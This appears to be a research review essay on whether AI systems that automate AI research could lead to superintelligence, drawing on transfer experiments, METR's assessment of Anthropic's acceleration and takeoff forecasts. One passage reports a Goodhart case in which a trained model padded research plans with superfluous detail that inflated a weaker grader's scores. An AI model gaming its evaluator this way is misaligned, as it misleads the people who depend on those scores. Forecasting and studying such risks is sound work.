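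Patel expects continual learning, the ability of an AI to learn on the job, to lead to a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Copies of an AI would take different jobs throughout the economy and send what they learned back to a shared model. People can't combine their experience like this, so the shared model could come to know more about work than any person does. Patel doesn't expect a sudden jump, because he thinks that human-level continual learning may take another five to ten years after the first working versions, and that the millionth AI consultant will learn little that the others haven't.

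If Reed and Patel are right about how AI will broaden, general intelligence probably comes before superintelligence. Patel says so directly when he describes continual learning as the main source of improvement on top of AGI. Reed doesn't discuss the order, but a system that masters one field after another would become an AGI on the way to superintelligence, as Drexler's collection of services would. It could move quickly from AGI to superintelligence only if it learned new fields very fast.

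### Having skills and being able to acquire them

A specialised research system, or a successor that it builds, could be hopeless at medicine when first deployed and superb at it a few weeks later. Testing its medical skill at the start would not show how quickly it can learn. A Portuguese test would likewise give zero to two people who don't speak the language, even if one can learn any language in a month and the other learns slowly.

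The claim depends only on this ability to acquire skills quickly. The system wouldn't count as a superintelligence until it had learned the skills, but it wouldn't need to have practised every field in advance. Reed's argument is most convincing if the system is supposed to have the skills already. Four replies are meant to show that a system without them could acquire them quickly.

Today's models need far more examples than people do, and automated researchers might find a way to close that gap. Reed answers that even an enormous gain in efficiency achieves nothing if the relevant data don't exist. This is true of a completely isolated system, but no company has to keep its system that isolated. If an AI could learn a job from a hundred real cases, as a good trainee might, a short trial with one hospital or law firm could be enough. The AI would still need real experience, but getting it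 might take weeks instead of years.

Reed also doubts that such efficiency is coming, because past gains seem to have come more from better data than from better algorithms. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but human researchers made those gains, and the reply is about what a vastly larger automated workforce might achieve.

An AI specialised in machine-learning research might develop an excellent learning method and use it to learn other fields on the job. Reed asks how researchers could tell which learning method was best without a diverse set of real problems to try it on. They could make use of the problems they do have, for example by letting a method learn from forty kinds of task and testing it on ten new ones. DeepMind's search for learning rules did this on a small scale, and the rule it found on one set of Atari games also worked on other games. *Connect the Dots* (2026)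 describes an early attempt with a language model, which practised learning from one task to the next in two artificial environments and was then tested on longer sequences of tasks and in unfamiliar environments. The preliminary results suggest that the skill can carry over. But games and puzzles have clear rules and quick results, and a method that learns them well might still learn little from something like a failed negotiation.

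Patel finds it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without the basic learning abilities of a child could find the algorithm for general intelligence, which people have been seeking for most of a century. AlphaGo's makers showed that a designer can lack the ability it is designing, but it must still be able to do research, and a long project involves a great deal of learning. Patel's objection therefore counts against the first link at least as much as the third.

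Keeping notes is the usual substitute for continual learning. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel compares this to a line of students who have never played the saxophone, each of whom tries it once and leaves notes for the next. However long the line, the notes won't let the last student play well at the first attempt. The comparison suits physical skills better than research, where notes can pass on most of a result, but perhaps not the judgement about which results to trust.

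AI companies are more optimistic about how soon they can solve continual learning. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that it is less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel's August post still describes it as a future development.

**Better simulation.** Reed's point about markets seems too strong, because some people are much better at business than others even though nobody can know in advance what buyers will choose. A superintelligence would only have to outperform the best of them under the same uncertainty, by guessing well and correcting itself quickly. His other point, that isolated researchers couldn't check their simulations, is harder to answer. Simulators work well where people know the rules, as in Go, or can compare the output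 with measurements, as in weather forecasting. An AI could build a detailed simulation of a peace negotiation from historical records, but only real negotiations would show whether the parties behaved as it predicted.

**Building practice tasks automatically.** If progress comes from one engineer spending a week on each training environment, a company could have AI build the environments instead. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's current computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Even at a week per task, that workforce could cover a great many skills. Setting a problem also takes less expertise than solving it. An AI reading a medical textbook could turn each result it didn't understand into an exercise, practise until it could solve it, and then move on to a harder chapter.

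This reply fits the narrow claim best, because building training tasks is a machine-learning skill. It also has the most direct experimental support. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) built a training course in research planning with almost no human work. A language model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and ten requirements that a good plan should meet. A second, smaller model practised writing plans, and a copy of it, kept unchanged during training, graded them against the requirements. Experts in machine learning preferred the trained model's plans to the original's 70% of the time.

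The method could be extended with little extra effort to medicine and to preprints from eight quantitative subjects, from physics to economics. A model trained only on medical papers also improved by 15% on machine-learning goals. The third link needs skill to transfer from machine learning to other fields, and this is the reverse, but it suggests that some of what makes a good research plan is the same in both fields.

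The experiment also produced a measured case of Goodhart's law. The trained model's score from a copy of itself rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps its score from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped keeping up. The plans also began to fill with superfluous detail that may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. Goel and colleagues used the stronger model's scores to decide when to stop training. They say a company working on the most capable model in the world, with no stronger model to use, would need human experts instead. They had such experts only for machine learning. For medicine they relied on a panel of AI models, so no medical expert checked whether the plans had improved.

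*SEAL* (2026) improves an agent and its training environment together. The agent's success rate at retail customer service, which it was not trained on, rose from 16.7% to 26.3%, more than three times the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. But each result comes from a single run, and the agent was still using software tools and being scored automatically.

Of the four replies, automatic task-building weakens Reed's argument most, because it replaces the week of human labour behind each skill. But it still requires knowledge of the field or testing in it. For example, someone has to know a good deal about medicine, or try a trained system on patients, to notice that the system is exploiting a quirk in its medical exercises.

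### Training on mathematics and code

Experiments on transfer test whether a system that improves in one field also improves in others it hasn't practised. Poor transfer wouldn't refute the claim, since the system could still build a separate learner for each new field, but strong transfer would make the third link much easier.

The standard reference is *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that were good at mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other fields. To find out why, they trained the same 14-billion-parameter model in different ways, using only mathematics. One version learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning, copying worked solutions from a stronger model.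 The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Copying solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
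| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every score in the table, which is more transfer than Reed's account suggests. But the gains were very uneven. Programming scores rose by 11 points and medical scores by less than 3, perhaps because medical questions depend more on facts that mathematics doesn't teach. Planning scores rose by a large amount with both methods, so the original model may have already had much of the ability without using it.

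Other researchers have found less transfer. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) tests a model at regular intervals during reinforcement learning on mathematics. By the first check, its results in other fields were already slightly worse than before training, and the gap grew as its mathematics improved. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model from Alibaba and a Gemma model from Google on Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse, so gains in mathematics did not reliably predict results in other fields.

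Cheng and colleagues also offer an explanation, based on the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions before and after training. They compared 16 answers to each question and grouped them by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Training had mostly made the model favour some strategies over others, although about 13% of its new answers used a strategy missing from the earlier sample. By their account, performance on a task in another field rises if the task needs a favoured strategy and falls if it needs one that training has made rarer.

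Every model in these studies had already learned from a wide range of text, which gave it strategies and knowledge that training on mathematics could draw out. A system trained only on machine-learning papers and code would have much less to draw out. Even the most favourable transfer results are therefore evidence about broad models given extra training, and may overstate how well a narrow model's skills would transfer.

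Transfer also depends on which field a model learns first. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models specialised in mathematics transferred their gains most widely, while database querying was the most isolated field. *Gym-V* (2026) reports that in visual puzzles, training on a broad range of tasks helped with unfamiliar ones, while narrow training could hurt. Training on one game made a model worse at another when it had learned a default strategy that was wrong for the new game. Machine-learning research draws on several skills at once, so it might transfer more widely than most specialities, but no model in these studies was trained on the whole of it.

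The third link most needs skills to transfer to open-ended work. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this transfer directly in *Where and What to Reward?* by giving copies of a small model the same amount of reinforcement learning. One copy practised mathematics problems with checkable answers. Another practised ordinary conversation and was scored by a reward model, a program trained on human preferences. Both ended up about equally good at mathematics and programming. On a standard comparison of conversation, the copy trained on mathematics rose from 4.3% to 29.9%, while the copy trained on conversation reached 61.2%. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, reached 30.3%.

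This is good evidence for part of Reed's view, because more practice on questions with right answers didn't make up for the missing human judgements. Skill did carry over from conversation to mathematics, which is encouraging for general training but doesn't help a system that starts with checkable work. However, the models were small, and another AI judged the conversations.

The skill that most plausibly generalises in these experiments is finishing a job. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a very large open model on 1,700 programming tasks. It improved on all six outside programming tests. On one, with projects far longer than any in its training, it completed 5 of 20, up from 1. Before training, it had often built most of a feature but dropped a requirement, tested too little, broken something that already worked or relied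 on an unchecked assumption. After training, it made these mistakes less often on the tasks they compared. They also report that in their earlier experiment, training on office work alone raised a model's score on a programming test from 20.5% to 26.3%. Checking one's work would help a lawyer or an event planner too. But all six tests in the newer study involved computer work, and the researchers work for Surge AI, which supplied the training data from its own task collections.

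### One common factor in many test scores

Test scores from large numbers of models appear to contradict Reed's claim that no single underlying ability is growing. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain why many scores rise and fall together. In 2024 the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac applied it to the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a single general factor explained much of the pattern, as it does in human intelligence testing. In 2025 Epoch AI found a similar main dimension in the scores of leading models.

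Because of how developers made the models, these results don't meet Chalmers's condition that skill at designing AI should correlate with other abilities. In a school where every pupil studies both history and mathematics, but some leave after four years and others after twelve, test scores in the two subjects will correlate strongly because pupils who stay longer learn more of both. But a pupil who spends twelve years on mathematics alone won't necessarily know any history.

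Nearly all language models learn from broad collections of text, but they differ in size and amount of training. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models tended to score higher on the general factor, so this factor may mostly measure how much broad training a model has received. AlphaFold and Stockfish would not fit the pattern, since neither can attempt tests outside its own field. Researchers would need a sample of models that differ in breadth of training as well as size to learn what narrow training does.

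Epoch's analysis contains a hint that a company's training choices can affect what its models are good at, even when all the models started broad. After the general dimension, the next most important one separated models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's models stood out so clearly on this dimension that Epoch jokingly called it "Claudiness".

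### How uneven the models of 2026 are

Early examples of jaggedness, such as models that passed law exams but lost at noughts and crosses, go out of date quickly. Ajeya Cotra gives more recent ones in an August 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, where she checked how ten forecasts she had made in January were turning out. AI had progressed much faster in mathematics than she had forecast. Several AI systems had got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions with proofs or counterexamples that a computer could verify.

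AI was far worse at planning events than at mathematics. Cotra knew of no AI that had organised a typical wedding for 100 guests from start to finish, and she couldn't establish whether one had managed a child's birthday party. Couples would gladly pay for such a service, so a lack of demand doesn't explain the gap. She suspects that agents' poor reliability and judgement would cause serious trouble in a real project of that size. Planning a wedding also involves caterers who don't reply and relatives who change their minds, whereas an Olympiad problem has a definite answer. We would expect this pattern if Reed's argument is right.

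Games give some idea of how quickly models learn something new. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model to finish Pokémon Red, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June a newer model, Claude Fable, finished a related game in about 50 hours, which Cotra thinks is close to what a ten-year-old would need. Agents have done much worse at Slay the Spire, a card game that demands more strategy. In one project, agents using software built for the game won 6 of 10 attempts at the easiest level and none of 21 at a slightly harder one. So models can now learn some unfamiliar tasks fairly quickly, but this ability is uneven.

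AI systems' abilities are also uneven within research. When Cotra wrote about the mathematical results, several people doubted that the agents could explain their discoveries well enough to write the papers. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6, which OpenAI released in September 2026, fails some debugging tasks in machine-learning research that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

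All these models had very broad training. A specialised research system would presumably have even more uneven abilities, so it would have more weaknesses to overcome before anything it built could count as superintelligent. However, progress in logistics has roughly matched Cotra's forecasts, so the weaker abilities are improving too. Her observations can't show whether that improvement spread from mathematics and programming or came from separate training, because AI companies train their models on all of these at once.

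## What has been observed inside AI companies

AI companies know far more than outsiders about how much AI speeds up their research and what they train it to do, but they publish little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look so far. METR, the nonprofit behind RE-Bench and the time horizon, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping with the research. This is the most direct evidence yet on the second link. It is also relevant to the first link, because METR describes what the AI can't yet do alone, but it has little to do with the third.

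### How METR examined Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, surveys and spending on AI agents. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of this material at length ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement). Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between making models more capable and safer.

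In exchange for this access, METR let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Readers get METR's conclusions and some of the figures behind them but can't check most of the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

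METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It isn't obvious which estimate would have suited the company, because fast progress may attract investors but also brings Anthropic closer to a point at which it has promised extra precautions.

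### Where the figure of two comes from

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had published lower estimates of its own. In its September system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5, it did not find a sustained doubling. According to thezvi, the estimate in that card was at least 1.5 times. The estimate in the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, was 1.7 times.

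| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

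Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Those models make it harder to believe that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace, as one could argue from the public models alone. However, outsiders can't test the unreleased models.

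The figure of 1.4 is more troubling. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case a comparison across companies would underrate Anthropic's models. The public version doesn't include enough information to choose between them.

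The index also covers only well-specified tasks, with clear goals and verifiable answers. If Reed's argument is right, progress should be fastest on these tasks, and METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to vaguer work. Scores on many of the benchmarks are close to the maximum, which makes further progress harder to measure. METR also thinks Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

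The figure may also be too low. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, lists evidence that some growth rates have risen again recently and that AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 seems about right for evidence like this. Even the bottom of that range would be a modest acceleration.

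### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration wasn't caused by faster growth in its training computing. Anthropic's computing has grown, but it was also growing before the acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thinks more staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but doesn't think they explain why it has lasted.

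METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic is now progressing at 1.9 times the old rate and would be progressing at about 1.2 times that rate without AI's help. The 80% is an expert judgement that outsiders can't reconstruct, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it. People at Anthropic still run the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, whereas I. J. Good's machine would have caused all of the acceleration by itself. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without a person's help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". AI research at Anthropic still depends on human researchers, so the first link has not been demonstrated even for a general model.

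METR had expected a smaller speedup. Ideas get harder to find, and much of AI's progress has come from more computing, so doubling the overall pace should take an enormous increase in some other input. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how large that increase would have to be. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

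Cotra's calculation has three steps. The first separates progress due to better software from progress due to more training compute. If each supplied half of the earlier progress, and compute keeps contributing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times.

The second step accounts for the computing that researchers need to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing for experiments contribute equally to software progress, using what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. Software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

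Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before. AI therefore has to help more each month just to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra guesses that its help now multiplies labour by about ten. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day. That is much more useful than having ten times as many researchers, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

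The result depends heavily on the starting figure. Under the same assumptions, and before allowing for harder ideas, a true speed-up of 1.3 would need only about 2.6 times as much labour, while a speed-up of 3 would need 25 times as much. The result also assumes that AI helps mainly by adding labour. If better ideas let Anthropic learn more from each experiment, it would need less extra labour.

Cotra's estimate also bears on the first link. If it is right, AI already has most of the skills in Tadepalli's model, though it uses them under people's direction. Tadepalli's formula calculates how far the tasks left to humans limit research output. By this formula, a tenfold increase in output requires AI to be able to do at least about 60% of the tasks, or 90% if extra work on one task can't make up for missing work on another.

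### What the acceleration implies for the feedback loop

The second link requires the models produced by faster research to speed up research again. Anthropic's results are consistent with this, because METR thinks AI's contribution has grown over the year, but one year is a short time in which to distinguish a one-time increase from a continuing one. It is also unclear whether the loop would sustain itself without more people and chips.

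The assessment doesn't test a software intelligence explosion either, because Anthropic's supply of computing kept growing. METR looked for limits that might slow Anthropic over the next 12 months, including the supply of computing for experiments, on which Whitfill and Wu's data supported opposite conclusions. It found no evidence of a significant limit, but it isn't confident in this finding because its understanding of the limits changed several times as more information arrived. Anthropic redacted the analysis, and I don't expect the argument over computing for experiments to end until a company publishes figures of this kind.

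### What the companies report about themselves

The companies' own measures show larger changes than METR's does. Each company chooses its own definitions, collects its own data and decides what to publish, so these figures are less trustworthy than an outside assessment and aren't comparable between companies.

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged (added to its software) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount was steady until 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it for engineers to copy, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity,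 because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The measure also leaves out deciding what to build, which is the part of research that the first link most depends on AI doing.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic rated how far AI has taken over its research. It reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from under 1% in February. At this level Claude still works under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the result would be off if Claude misjudged its own role. The rise is steep enough that some of it is probably real, but I would put little weight on the exact percentage.

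The largest numbers come from asking employees. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Cotra points out that 12 is surprisingly close to her estimate of ten. This may be a coincidence. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

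In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The survey had a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that could affect the answers, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated responses to such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, which METR then found in the autumn.

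In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction, while people set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Agents that need this much help can still save a researcher a great deal of time, but their work is even less like independent research than Kirgis and colleagues' six-day projects, where the agents had to choose their own experiments and chose badly.

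OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its current claim is about research that people have already divided into well-defined tasks, the kind of work Paleka expected AI to take over first.

### Thresholds for automated research

Anthropic has promised to act when AI speeds up its progress enough. Cotra summarises the definition of "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, as it stood from July 2026. There are two conditions:

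- Overall capabilities are advancing, or Anthropic expects them to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The cause is plausibly AI's automation of the research, and not faster growth in computing or other inputs.

By the time it reaches this point, the company plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

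Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

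METR objected to the wording "less than two" because "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

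In the documents for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on METR's assessment. The difference between 1.9 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either figure, so having a precise threshold doesn't settle whether Anthropic has met it. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

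Neither condition depends on how many kinds of work the AI can do. An AI that knew nothing of law or medicine would count if it made Anthropic's models improve twice as fast. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also listed AI self-improvement as a separate category, alongside biological and chemical risks and cybersecurity, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had separate levels for machine-learning research. So the companies thought it worth preparing for automated research without waiting for general intelligence. This doesn't mean they expected a narrow system to do the research, since they could want a warning without expecting that.

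### What kind of AI does the work

Anthropic speeds up its research with a series of newer, unreleased versions of Claude, the general model it sells to lawyers, programmers and students. METR calls the latest three Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. 80,000 Hours says they are better than any model the public has seen.

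These are broad models put to a narrow use, so METR's measurements don't directly show how well a specialised research system would do. They do show what such a system would have to compete with. A company with a broad model this useful would want a narrow one only if it were much cheaper or much better at the same work.

A general model can still lean towards research if its developer trains it mostly on coding and experiments. Paleka thinks companies are moving this way, and the lopsided profile that Epoch AI found in Anthropic's models would fit his view. METR saw figures for the computing used in training across many domains, which might show how far Anthropic concentrates on coding and experiments, but Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data. Heavy training on code wouldn't establish that a company was aiming for a research model, since customers also pay for help with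 programming. Stronger evidence would be a company giving up ability in other fields to make its model better at research, and nothing in METR's published findings suggests that Anthropic has done so.

Companies that build tools specifically for research have mostly started from general models too, as Sakana AI did with its paper-writing system and Google DeepMind with AlphaEvolve. DeepMind's learning rule Disco103 is an exception, but it covers only one part of machine learning. OpenAI describes its planned AI researcher as a model that can advance deep learning and alignment (making AI do what people intend). This describes the model's job, so it fits either a specialised system or a general model with a speciality.

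Anthropic uses its best models internally before releasing them, which also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether general intelligence came first. The public could not have tested Models 2, 3 and 4 while they were helping with research. Three training runs ended within about four months, though this isn't a generation time in Ord's sense, because each run may have taken months and the runs may have overlapped. If one of these models, or one like them, reached the human level at most cognitive work, it could be helping to train its replacement before anyone outside the company had the chance to call it an AGI.

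## What researchers and forecasters expect

METR's assessment shows how much AI already helps with research at one company, but not whether AI will reach human level first in research or in general ability. Several groups have surveyed AI researchers and forecasters with good track records about the future. The answers show how much respondents disagree about the order and speed of events, but much less about the narrow route to superintelligence, because few surveys ask whether the first automated researcher would be good at anything else.

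### What AI researchers expect

Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports how far eight researchers expected AI to take over their work in the next five years. All eight thought that coding and debugging would drive the change, but they disagreed about the pace. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions. Two expected only a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. Six doubted that AI could soon complete two sample tasks alone: replacing a component of a language model and testing the result, and fixing an obscure bug.

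After two years, the optimists look closer to the truth, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested handled the engineering well. But two of the eight objected that their own work was more open-ended than the sample tasks, and the same agents did badly on open-ended work.

A larger study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026), reports on interviews conducted with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, and five worked for other companies or nonprofits. The team found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

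Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This isn't an estimate of the profession's views, and Field and colleagues don't present it as one. They invited 182 people, and the 157 who didn't take part may well find the subject less interesting or less plausible.

On the first link, 17 participants described roughly the same path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole projects. A company researcher said that a model that is really good at coding "is almost already very good at ML R&D". Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder. Two thought that AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. A doctoral student said this might be because most research ideas are mediocre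 and a few are enormously valuable, experts with decades of experience have trouble telling them apart, and models tend to learn what is typical.

On the second link, only two participants clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive. Eleven mentioned the supply of computing power and five mentioned data. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas.

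Participants explained this divide in different ways. One who had worked at a leading company said that people there had seen earlier objections to AI progress proved wrong. Sceptics answered that the companies depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate, and several participants noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. A student said that anyone who raises the subject among academics risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers probably know more about the newest models, but if they joined because they already believed in rapid progress, their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks. The interviews ended just before October 2025, the month from which METR measures Anthropic's acceleration, so some of the academics may have changed their minds since.

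### Why the evidence does not settle the dispute

In July 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters together for a day and a half. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. They describe four:

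- AI does a growing share of the research, and the gain in productivity rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold.
- AI does a growing share of the research, but the results are too meagre to keep the acceleration going, and abilities level off early.
- AI takes over some tasks, such as writing code, and the tasks it can't do hold everything else back.
- AI takes over some tasks, and people keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't do yet.

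The first picture corresponds to returns to research effort above 1, and the second to returns below 1. The third resembles the ceiling in Tadepalli's model when only efficiency improves. The last has no counterpart in the growth models, which don't include new kinds of human work that appear as AI takes over the old ones. If the last picture is right, a system could automate every current research task and research would still require people.

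More data might not show which side is right, because each can explain away evidence against its view. In 2025, for example, leading models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon improve. When AI takes over more research tasks, one side expects the gains to speed up the remaining work, and the other replies that the easy tasks were automated first. METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace can be disputed in the same way, because the underlying measure covers only well-specified tasks.

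Toner and colleagues suggest recording whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones. If they do, that would favour the fourth picture. Measuring how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing them, and finally to setting a research direction would also help. But evidence about that final step may arrive only shortly before full automation.

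### Forecasts that put the milestones in order

The best-known forecast of this sequence is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The accompanying analysis, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), assumes that the first milestone arrives in March 2027 and estimates how long the others would take if training compute did not grow. The table's last column gives the speed of software progress relative to what people could achieve without AI.

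| Milestone | What the system can do | Median date | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Do the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coder, but 30 times faster and in many copies | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the whole job of the best AI researcher, with the same advantages in speed and numbers | July 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Surpass the best AI researcher by twice as much as the best surpasses the company's median one | November 2027 | 250 times |
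| Artificial superintelligence | Surpass the best professional by a similar margin at every cognitive task | April 2028 | 2,000 times |

The two researcher milestones resemble a specialised research system, because their definitions mention only AI research. But Kokotajlo and Lifland don't expect systems that reach them to be narrow. They think general abilities will improve along the way. They agree with Erdil and Barnett that AI research takes a broad set of abilities, but still expect companies to automate it early.

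They estimate how long people would need to cross each gap without AI, then adjust for AI's growing speed-up. Their median estimates without AI are 19 years from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one, and another 95 years from there to superintelligence. With AI doing the work, their median for the last gap is about two months, with an 80% interval from about four days to more than a century.

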